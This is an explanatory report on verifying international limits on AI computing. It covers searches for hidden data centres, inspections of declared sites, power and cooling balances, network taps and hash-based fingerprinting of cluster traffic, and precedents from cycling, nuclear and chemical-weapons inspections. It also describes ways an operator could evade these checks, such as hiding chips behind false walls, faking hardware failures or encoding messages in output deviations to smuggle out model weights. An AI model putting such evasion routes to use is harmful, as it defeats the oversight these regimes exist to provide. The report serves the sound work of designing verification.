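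Knowing who bought a chip does not reveal where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI searches for data centres using satellite images, building permits and other local documents. For Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers had to combine land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment, because the computers are spread over tents, rented space and Meta's own buildings. By November 2025, the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue held about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide.

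Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites, so such a search could find more than 15 per cent. But Epoch AI expects that no news report, rumour or database mentions some data centres, and it says that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. Local rules also differ on which documents are public. The method works best when companies file honest permits, which someone hiding a data centre might not do.

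A record of custody would be more useful than a record of sales. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which inspectors would randomly sample chips and confirm their owners and locations at every stage from the factory to their destruction. Hard-to-fake identification numbers, and possibly cameras, would support the checks. An owner who could not produce a sampled chip would go on the list of suspects. The system's weakness is that inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of the millions of chips sold before the records begin.

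Data centres also need specialised power and cooling equipment, and Baker and colleagues suggest that its suppliers' public statements and confidential documents could reveal an undeclared site. This should work best for large sites, because smaller ones can use the same chillers as hospitals and supermarkets.

Financial audits could show whether an organisation has spent more than its declared computers would explain. An organisation can forge its accounts, but it needs people to help, and any of them might reveal the forgery.

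### People who know about the site

Building and running a large AI system takes many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers, who might know about a hidden building without knowing what its computers do.

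A formal whistleblower programme would give these people a safe way to report a violation. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, so that they can notice what is missing. Employees would also meet inspectors in person at regular intervals, which would make it harder for the employer to stop a report. Rewards and anonymity could also encourage employees to come forward, and the UCI hopes its own rewards will encourage people to report hidden motors.

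How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. A state might use a small, carefully chosen staff and watch them closely. AI also does a growing share of the engineering, so fewer people may need to know. But people still have to build the site and repair the machines.

Splitting a cluster over many sites exposes it to more people. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip island needs about one hands-on repair a year. A network of 130 islands would need at least one or two full-time technicians. Electricians, internet providers and the host's staff might also notice an unusual installation.

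Interviews can reveal a violation even when nobody means to disclose it. Inspectors would ask different employees the same limited set of agreed questions and look for conflicting answers. Staff who had rehearsed a story might still deceive the inspectors, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for this purpose because others could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation, by recruiting sources, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from these agencies rather than through its own work. But an intelligence agency may refuse to explain how it knows something, so other countries cannot easily check its claim. A country with weak intelligence services would have to rely on a stronger one, which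 might have its own reasons for making an accusation.

Nobody has measured how often tips about hidden AI chips would be right, but electricity theft offers a rough comparison. Parshall cites 2024 figures from the Spanish company Endesa, which found theft in about 17 per cent of its 428,000 inspections and in about 20 per cent of the 17,500 that followed tips from the public. Inspections that followed tips were therefore only slightly more likely to find theft, and they found far fewer cases. A tip about a hidden cluster would be most valuable where there is no meter to read.

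### Under water and under ground

Ordinary satellites could not see a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, published in September 2026, examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s there.

Companies have already put smaller systems under water. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. Microsoft's capsule drew 240 kilowatts, whereas the imagined cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times as much. According to the study, the difference in scale is not a serious obstacle, because submarine cables already carry larger loads and seawater provides the cooling.

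Repairs are the main problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land fix many such faults by hand, for example by unplugging and reconnecting a connector, but nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule. The operator would need a great deal of spare equipment and would still lose time. The study concludes that only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost would try it.

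Such a cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. In most open coastal water, it would warm the surface by less than the temperature naturally varies. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of its transformers, probably from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But a country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its coast, so the microphones would usually have to be inside it. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency.

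Inspectors would have a better chance of finding such a site during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables it would need. Few shipyards can build the pressure hulls. Satellites can monitor these ships and shipyards, but the monitoring would miss any work finished before it began. Later visits by repair ships might still reveal the site.

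According to the study, underground sites and disguised industrial buildings are more likely locations than the seabed. Technicians can walk into a mine or a warehouse, and equipment can reach an ordinary industrial building in normal deliveries. The study also suggests that these sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but it does not calculate how much easier. An underground site with its own power supply would also fall outside Parshall's analysis, which leaves off-grid power for later work.

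### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten compared methods for finding hidden sites of four sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. Every method is less effective for smaller sites, and the methods differ in whose help the inspector needs.

| Method | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
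| Aircraft and drones | The state that controls the airspace | They see only the outside of the building |
| Electricity records | The electricity company | Other businesses have similar loads |
| Informants and documents | Employees, suppliers or officials | Small sites have fewer staff and leave fewer records |

Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about electricity records than Parshall. They point out that a site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, as do many of the millions of mid-size commercial customers. Parshall answers that few of those customers draw a steady load day and night, so a cluster on its own meter should stand out. The two papers largely agree about a cluster behind a larger customer's meter, since Parshall can only count the larger customers that could be hosting one and visit some of them at random.

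Because small sites are hard to find, some researchers would rather track the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips are closer than buildings to the activity that an agreement would limit, and that they come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If inspectors recorded every new chip as it left the factory, no new chips could reach a hidden site unnoticed. Inspectors would then only have to search for older chips, which become less useful as better ones appear.

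Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to keep track of a chip. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately, but it requires access to every site. Alternatively, the chip could prove its location by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometres from the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better security before inspectors could rely on this method.

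Tracking would also have to be extremely accurate. On Parshall's assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations needs about 20,000 H100s for two years. Those chips would be about 0.1 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. The roughly one million chips that may have no known owner would be enough for 50 such runs, although they probably belong to many different owners. Inspectors can therefore use chip records to decide where to look, but not yet to rule out a hidden cluster.

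Training spread over many sites strengthens the case for tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of, say, 5,000 chips could together carry out a run too large for any one of them, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. A custody record works the same way whether the missing chips are in one building or a hundred, but a search for buildings gets harder when each site is smaller and more places could host it.

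Parshall's figures show that splitting a run also makes it harder for the violator, because every island needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. If each 16-chip island kept to the draft treaty's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, a run of 10^27 operations would need 33,838 sites instead of 1,313, and about 10 random inspections a year would probably find one of them. These numbers come from a simulation, since nobody knows how much harder the largest training runs become when they are split up.

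For a run of 10^25 operations, the same memory limit raises the number of sites only from 13 to 15. Small islands therefore threaten an agreement with a low training limit much more than one with a high limit. The 13 islands contain 208 chips in total. To rule out such a network in the United States, inspectors would need either records in which fewer than one chip in 100,000 worldwide is unaccounted for, or about 24,000 successful inspections a year.

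## Checking a declared data centre for hidden chips

Inspectors visiting a declared data centre first have to find out whether it contains chips that are not on the operator's list. No international inspectorate appears to have done this yet. The most detailed proposals come from Baker and colleagues, and most of the steps would be familiar to an auditor: checking the building, counting the stock, comparing the bills, sealing the results and returning without warning.

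Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s, which draw about 100 megawatts at 1 kilowatt each, and hides another 1,000 in the same building. At eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack (the cabinet that holds them), the hidden chips fill about 30 racks, compared with 3,125 racks of declared chips.

### Comparing the building with its plans

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities against their declared designs, a practice called design information verification. Its inspectors visit during and after construction to look for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster.

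Inspectors need the floor plans and the drawings of power cables, cooling pipes and network fibre. Fibre is thin enough to hide almost anywhere, but power and cooling equipment is bulky. Removing 1 megawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C would take about 24 litres a second, which requires a pipe roughly 12 cm wide. While the walls and floors are still open, inspectors can follow each pipe and cable to its end. In a finished building, they can measure the rooms and compare the total with the outside dimensions. If a strip of floor is unaccounted for, or a pipe disappears into a wall, they would have good reason to open the wall.

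Most differences from the plans will have an innocent explanation. Builders change designs, and operators leave space for growth and install spare cooling units so that one failure does not stop the site. Public statements are even less reliable than old plans. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company announcements for xAI's Colossus and for Khazna's data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both. Construction delays or optimistic press releases could explain such inconsistencies, so inspectors should work from the builder's drawings and ask about each change.

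This check works best on new buildings. At a site finished before any agreement existed, inspectors have missed the chance to look inside the walls. Baker and colleagues treat design checks, cameras and site inspections as supplements to stronger methods, because a determined state could get round any one of the three.

### Counting racks and checking serial numbers

The inspectors next walk through every room and compare the racks with the declared inventory, which should list each rack's position, its servers and the serial numbers of its chips. In the example, an operator who had put the hidden chips in the open would have 3,155 racks instead of 3,125. But an unlisted rack may contain only storage drives or network switches, so the inspectors would have to look inside. Counting racks can also miss hidden chips, for instance if the operator has replaced ordinary processors in a declared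 rack with AI chips.

Checking the serial numbers of a random sample can reveal such substitutions, but what inspectors can find depends on how they draw the sample. If they pick numbers from the operator's list and ask to see those chips, they may discover that some are missing, perhaps moved to a secret site, but they will never find an extra one. To find extra chips, they have to pick positions in the building and check whatever is there against the list. About one server in 100 is undeclared in the example, so a random sample of 300 servers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. This assumes that the inspectors can reach every server. If the hidden ones are behind a false wall, even checking every serial number in the accessible rooms would not find them.

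An operator could also copy a declared chip's label onto an undeclared chip. Reading the number through software is not much safer, because the operator's own computers supply it. Inspectors can make copying harder by checking the whole sample quickly and stopping all movement between halls, so nobody can show them the same server twice.

They also have to decide how closely to examine each server. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four levels:

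- Inspectors look at the equipment from outside, which they could do for most of a site.
- They open a server, which interrupts its work but can reveal undeclared hard drives.
- They X-ray a component and compare the image with one of a part they know to be genuine, as electronics buyers already do to detect counterfeits.
- They take a component apart completely, which destroys it.

As in cycling, the cheapest check covers the most objects. But while an X-ray of a bicycle can reveal a hidden motor, an X-ray of a chip can only show that the part differs from its official design, for example because someone has added a transmitter. It would not identify an undeclared H100, because the chip would match the reference image.

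Repairs will produce many innocent mismatches. At the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, 100,000 chips would have about 48 interruptions a day, or 4,300 in 90 days. If one in four led to a replacement, the operator would replace nearly 1,100 chips, more than the number hidden in the example. The inspectors therefore need the repair log, the suppliers' delivery and return records, and any faulty chips on the site. Without the faulty chips or proof of their return, the log is weak evidence, because an operator could report healthy chips as broken and send them elsewhere.

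### Balancing the electricity and the cooling

Chips behind a false wall still need electricity. Inspectors can add up all the power that enters the site and subtract everything they can account for:

unexplained power = grid supply + on-site generation − declared racks − cooling − other known loads

Baker and colleagues suggest metering the units that distribute power to the servers in the declared racks, so that inspectors do not have to predict how much power 100,000 chips should draw, which varies with their workload. BC Hydro used the same kind of calculation to find stolen electricity.

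The sum will be wrong if some power arrives by a route without a meter, such as a hidden cable or a backup generator. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) reports almost 40 diesel generators at one site. A single large generator could run the 1,000 hidden chips, but it would burn roughly 600,000 litres of diesel in 90 days, so inspectors could look for the extra deliveries. A gas turbine connected to a pipeline needs no deliveries, so inspectors would have to check its fuel meter too.

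Even with every route metered, the result has a margin of error. If it is 1 per cent, the inspectors could miss 1 megawatt at a 100-megawatt site, which is enough for the 1,000 hidden H100s. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40 per cent utilisation, in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) these would perform

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

They would need about 290 days to reach 10^25.

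The time also depends on how efficient the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Huawei's Horinger site had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power in November 2026, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The worldwide average is about 1,500 per megawatt, or 670 watts per H100-equivalent.

| Type of chip | H100-equivalents hidden by 1 megawatt | Days to reach 10^25 operations |
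|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 480 | 600 |
| H100s | 1,000 | 290 |
| Worldwide average | 1,500 | 190 |

A training run of 10^25 operations is small by 2026 standards. The 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expected at Colossus 2 could complete it in about five hours at 40 per cent utilisation. The 1,000 hidden chips would need almost two and a half years to do the work that Meta's 16,384 H100s did in 54 days of training Llama 3 in 2024. A 1 per cent error at a 100-megawatt site is therefore too small to hide the training of a model that competes with the leading ones.

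An operator could still use the hidden chips to break an agreement with a low training limit, or to run a forbidden model that already exists. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a chip of the H100's generation can produce 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, a second. At that rate, 1,000 chips could run 40,000 copies of a model at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. The same percentage error hides more chips at a larger site. At New Carlisle, which has about 1,037 megawatts, an error of 1 per cent would hide about 10,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days.

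More meters can reduce the error, but only if their errors are independent. If the racks are divided among 100 meters and each is off by 1 per cent at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.1 per cent. If all 100 have the same fault and read 1 per cent high, the total is also 1 per cent high, which would mask a hidden cluster drawing that much power. Inspectors should therefore test the meters against an instrument of their own.

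Inspectors can also measure the heat that the cooling water carries away, which equals the water's flow multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. This would reveal a cluster that gets its electricity through a hidden cable but shares the building's cooling. This measurement is no more precise than the electricity check, since an error of 0.1°C in a rise of 10°C is already 1 per cent. Counting the fans outside, as Epoch AI does, is a rougher check on the declared load because it gives the cooling capacity, including spare units, rather than the heat actually removed.

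Changes in the weather can cause innocent mismatches in both checks. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. A discrepancy that appears for an hour on a hot afternoon is therefore weak evidence of hidden chips. A hidden training cluster would produce a discrepancy that continues day and night for weeks, but so would a faulty meter.

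### Sealing the count and coming back

A count is out of date as soon as somebody moves a server. To keep it accurate, inspectors can seal what they have checked and install cameras. Baker and colleagues recommend tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. Data centres already have security cameras, but the operator controls them.

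Sealing every server would be impractical. If each of the 48 daily interruptions meant opening a server, technicians could break the seals on about a third of the servers in 90 days. Seals make more sense on things that nobody needs to open, such as empty rooms, unused cable ducts and the inspectors' own meters. Cameras can cover the doors and loading bays that any new chips must pass through. MIRI suggests encasing the inspectors' own devices in clear resin that contains reflective particles. The inspectors record the particles' random pattern, which would be hard to restore after someone had cut the resin open.

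In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, Cankaya doubts that seals and tamper-evident devices can give full protection against a highly capable state. Cankaya would add continuous monitoring of the perimeter, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch, possibly by guards from different backgrounds. The seals would then need only random checks.

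A technician dealing with a water leak may break a seal, and a power cut may stop a camera. Inspectors can then recount the racks that somebody could have reached during the gap. If the operator's explanation does not fit the evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, and finally to a temporary pause of the cluster or a partial penalty. Cankaya argues that the parties should agree on the procedure in advance and test the equipment to learn what false alarms it produces. Otherwise a cheat can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, or inspectors can treat every malfunction as cheating and destroy the agreement.

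The last step is to return without warning. Just as a cycling team might show officials one bicycle and race on another, an operator could prepare a building for a planned visit. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kg, so the 125 hidden servers weigh around 16 tonnes. An operator could truck them away with a few days' notice but would struggle to do so with an hour's notice. Switching them off takes much less time, so the inspectors should first check recent meter records for a sudden drop in power. They can then watch the exits and check a fresh random sample.

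Chips that arrived since the last visit are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI expects the Horinger site to grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and a site growing that fast will often have crates of new chips that are not yet on the list. The operator should be able to match the crates to recent delivery papers, and an agreement would have to set a deadline for declaring new chips.

### Declared chips, undeclared work

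Even if the inspectors find every chip on the list and no others, the operator could still have broken the agreement. The 100,000 declared chips could perform 10^25 operations in about three days, a hundred times faster than 1,000 hidden chips could, and then return to permitted work.

An X-ray can show the shape of a motor, but a forbidden training run can use the same chips, cables and cooling as a permitted one. Inspectors therefore need evidence of what the chips computed.

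One approach is to check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running. Baker and colleagues would attach analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power, temperature and electromagnetic signals, and use them to count the hours that each chip was active. The inspectors then calculate

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

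and look for hours left over. They would also re-run random parts of the declared work on secure computers, to check that the operator really did it.

The difficulty is knowing the chips' utilisation. In 90 days, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, a declared training run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations would account for all of them. But if the operator's engineers had secretly reached 44 per cent, the run would have taken only 91 per cent of the time. The remaining time would be enough for about 3 × 10^25 secret operations, ten times as many as the 1,000 hidden chips could perform in the same 90 days. A modest mistake about utilisation can therefore hide more computation than a 1 per cent metering error can.

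Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume a high utilisation, close to the best anyone achieves in practice, so that a cheat gains little by being efficient. They note that training commonly reaches about 50 per cent utilisation. An honest operator with slower software could not then account for all its chip-hours, so they propose giving such operators technical help.

Inspectors could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy used, or compare the pattern of power use with what the declared work should produce. The first method is imprecise because the energy per operation depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. The second might fail if an operator can do the work in fewer hours and imitate the expected pattern. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide.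 One per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues still list designing suitable sensors, or identifying existing ones, as an open problem.

Some early tests have used measurements of this kind. Cankaya describes an automated inspector that Hausenloy and Li built with Anthropic's Claude. It used records of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature to classify chips as training a model or running one, and to estimate the model's size. This could help enforce a complete ban on training at a site. It would help little with a rule that permits some training runs and forbids others, and Cankaya considers the split between training and other work too coarse for that purpose.

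### Recording the traffic

More detailed evidence could come from network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. During training, chips constantly exchange numbers, and inspectors could compare a record of these exchanges with what the declared work should have produced. Taps between individual chips would capture the most data, but Baker and colleagues expect them to be very difficult to add, because manufacturers package the chips and their connections closely together. Taps between servers would be easier to install. Each might have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples.

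In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps inside a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of its total cost. For the Horinger site, which Epoch AI values at $6.4 billion, that would be $13 million to $96 million. Analysing the tapped data is harder than providing the hardware, because the analysis has to show that a cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem.

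Cankaya and colleagues avoid the heaviest internal traffic by recording what enters and leaves the cluster. Their proposal relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data gives a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data. The system would work as follows:

1. A device at the boundary of the cluster calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends them to the inspectors, while the operator stores the traffic itself.
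2. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
3. Computers in the facility repeat the declared computation and check that it produces the same output and the same hash.

The inspectors receive only hashes, so they do not see customers' messages or the model. The operator cannot rewrite the records later, because the new data would not match the old hashes. If the operator had falsified one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records would give a 96 per cent chance of exposing it, regardless of the volume of traffic.

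Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors. To remove places where an operator could hide a message, the device overwrites free fields in the data packets with random values that both sides help to generate, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule so their timing carries no information.

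Cankaya and colleagues calculated that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster answering users' questions at full speed would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. They expect the real amount of data to be far smaller, because the calculation assumes that each token travels in its own uncompressed packet. A demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

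Nobody appears to have built one yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, but their example cluster would send out roughly 8,000 times as much. Similar components already work at high speed. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from packets. The remaining engineering task is to combine such parts and let skilled attackers try to defeat them.

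In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about the computations in a data centre, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme also needs special devices inside data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can run the tests confidentially.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the fingerprinting proposal, the largest of which is in the model's own output. Rounding differences between computers can change which token a model produces, so the check has to tolerate small deviations, and an operator could use these to encode a message. They estimate that the deviations could carry 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips at full speed, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes every computation exactly repeatable would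 close most of this gap, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026.

The system also fails if data can leave by another route, such as a hidden radio, a signal in the power cables or a drive in someone's pocket. MIRI estimates that the parts for shielding, jamming and sensors would cost less than 1 per cent of the cluster's cost, but this figure comes from a three-week survey, not a working installation. The proposal also does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre.

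Finally, the device makes it hard to get results out of the cluster, but it does not stop an operator from doing secret work inside. This is a strong obstacle if the operator wants to use a large model elsewhere, but a weak one if the operator trains and uses the model in the same building and needs only a short answer from it. The operator could get about 1,000 bits a day past the device just by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want inspectors to combine fingerprinting with checks on how the chips spend their time. Those checks again depend on knowing how efficiently the operator's software runs.

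## Who may enter, and what they may see

UCI officials are rarely refused entry, because a team that locks them out cannot race. AI inspectors would need permission from a company or a state to enter a data centre, and an honest host may have good reasons to refuse.

### What a racing licence commits a rider to

Nobody may ride in an official race without a licence. Under the UCI's *Part 1 General Organisation of Cycling as a Sport* (2025), anyone who applies for one agrees to obey the UCI's rules. Managers, coaches, mechanics and drivers need licences too. Officials may check equipment before, during or after a race, and may seize a bicycle whether or not anyone rode it. The UCI can keep a non-compliant bicycle until the disciplinary case ends.

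Under the UCI's *Part 12 Discipline and Procedures* (2025), the presence of a bicycle with a motor "at any location related to a cycling event" is technological fraud, and both the rider and the team are guilty. An earlier version of this rule was enough to convict Van den Driessche over a spare bicycle. After the Milan–San Remo race in March 2015, officials checked 36 bicycles, including some they had taken from team trucks, according to Cyclingnews' *UCI introduces new sanctions against motorised doping*.

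In June 2025 the UCI gave itself wider powers, which it described to its members as a way to improve its investigations (UCI, 2025). It is now fraud to supply, request, accept, fit or disguise a motor meant for a race. Cases no longer expire, whereas the UCI's *Titre 12 Discipline et procédures* (2019) set a ten-year limit. When the UCI suspects fraud, it can demand interviews, telephone bills, bank statements, computers, passwords and "full and unlimited access" to premises for unannounced inspections. It must consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and must keep what it learns confidential unless a case or the law requires disclosure.

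The UCI can search a team's workshop as well as its bicycles. But its authority over people comes from their licence or their work in the sport, so it probably doesn't extend to an independent engineer who builds motors for private customers.

The UCI's fraud article no longer sets fixed penalties. Those the UCI presented in 2018 had disappeared from the article by February 2019. The Disciplinary Commission can disqualify a rider, impose a suspension or a permanent ban, and add a fine of 1,000 to 100,000 Swiss francs. It can double a fine or suspension for a repeat offence, and the team is liable for its rider's fine. A mechanic or manager found guilty of technological fraud, or of complicity in it, can no longer get a staff licence, which may deter the helpers a cheating rider needs.

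### Drug testers at two in the morning

On the night of 18 July 2026, drug testers from the International Testing Agency, which runs the UCI's anti-doping programme, woke the two leading riders in the Tour de France. Morgan (2026), in *UCI responds to concerns about Tour de France overnight anti-doping controls*, reported that they came to Jonas Vingegaard's hotel room at 2 a.m. and visited Tadej Pogačar at 5 a.m. The riders had a mountain stage that day.

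Vingegaard crashed near the end of the stage, broke a collarbone and left the race. According to BikeRadar, Pogačar suggested that the disturbed sleep might have contributed, though one crash is not enough evidence to establish that. Another rider, Remco Evenepoel, called the early tests "very disrespectful", according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. The riders' association also raised concerns.

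The riders' licences already obliged them to take drug tests, but the agency still went to court before waking them. The public prosecutor's office confirmed that it had asked a Paris judge to authorise the tests, according to SuperSport's *Judge approved night-time Tour de France doping tests* (2026). Domestique's *French judge authorised nighttime Tour doping tests on Pogacar and Vingegaard* (2026), citing L'Équipe, described the procedure as rarely used, with a high legal threshold. BikeRadar compared it to a search warrant and reported that nobody had used it since it entered French law in 2015.

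On 22 July UCI (2026) defended the tests. It acknowledged that they disturb riders' rest and said night tests were an exceptional measure for "limited and justified circumstances".

These were drug tests, not bicycle checks, but data centre operators would probably make similar complaints. An inspection that interrupts a training run costs the operator money even if it finds nothing. An operator that has agreed to inspections in general can still object to a particular one. The French procedure offers a possible compromise, because a judge reviewed the reasons in advance without warning the riders. BikeRadar reported that the judge gave permission before the race began.

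### What an inspector could learn or steal

The UCI describes its bicycle scanners as "non-intrusive". A scan shows the inside of a frame, which contains few secrets because rivals can usually buy the same frame and X-ray it. The UCI requires racing equipment to be on sale to the public, and even a prototype must go on sale within 12 months of its first race.

A data centre contains much more valuable secrets than a bicycle. The most valuable are often a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying for the training. A one-terabyte model fits on a drive that an inspector could carry in a pocket. The chips' design and how the operator connects them could help a competitor build a better cluster. Customers' data may include medical records, company plans or government documents.

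States also have security worries, because their armed forces and intelligence agencies use data centres and the location of a large cluster may itself be sensitive. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose moving most AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities. One advantage they mention is that other states could disable these facilities more easily if the owner broke the agreement. Military planners in the host country would therefore see the declaration as a list of targets.

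Secrecy is a weaker objection to searching for hidden hardware than to checking what the chips computed. Inspectors can count servers, compare serial numbers and read a power meter without seeing any weights or customer data. The remaining danger is that they bring something in or take something out, so the host can search them at the door and forbid phones and drives.

If the host supplies the measuring instruments, the inspectors cannot trust the readings. The inspectors can instead bring several identical instruments. The host picks one at random to take apart and keep, and the inspectors use another. This gives each side some protection against tampering by the other.

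### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency built its inspection system around declarations. From the early 1970s, states that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons signed safeguards agreements that required them to declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors compared the states' accounts with the material at declared facilities, but on routine inspections they could visit only agreed points within those facilities. The agency could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had little practical ability to search for undeclared sites.

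This weakness became clear in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors given wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre. The agency had regularly inspected declared material there, but had not checked all the buildings where the secret work was done.

In 1992 the agency found that North Korea's declaration did not match measurements of its plutonium. The following year, based partly on intelligence from member states, it asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

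The agency's board responded to these failures with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it have to declare more of their nuclear activities and allow "complementary access", which lets inspectors look for undeclared material and activities. Under the protocol's text, a visit works as follows:

1. If the agency has found an inconsistency, it normally gives the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.
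2. It gives at least 24 hours' written notice and states its reasons. If inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site, they need to give only two hours' notice to enter another building there, or less in exceptional cases.
3. The inspectors look around, measure radiation and take samples. The state may send officials with them, as long as these don't delay the inspectors.
4. The state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help others build a weapon. It may not use this to stop the agency from establishing that nothing undeclared is there.

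Inspectors may enter only during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The agency can also name any other place in the country for environmental sampling. If the state cannot let the inspectors in, it has to try to satisfy them at a neighbouring place or by other means.

Nuclear inspectors can take samples, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. Work with uranium scatters tiny particles that a cloth wiped over a surface can pick up years later. Computation leaves no such residue, so if an operator removes the servers and wipes the drives, inspectors may find heavy power cables and large cooling pipes but nothing to show what ran there.

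Scher and colleagues report that 144 states allowed complementary access by June 2025, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Intrusive inspection is therefore routine in much of the world. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats the United States and China as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to open all their civilian nuclear sites to inspectors. Both voluntarily open only some, so the two leading AI powers have less experience hosting these inspections than most countries.

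### Inspection at another state's demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, contains a stronger power. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not the host has declared it. The host has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection, and the convention and its verification annex set a timetable:

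1. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive. This takes a three-quarters majority of all its members.
2. The OPCW tells the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
3. The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land.
4. The host has to bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing, and let them inside within 108 hours.
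5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it.

A host given the shortest notice could know about an inspection five days before anyone enters. Inspectors can watch the exits for much of that time, which makes it risky to drive away anything large.

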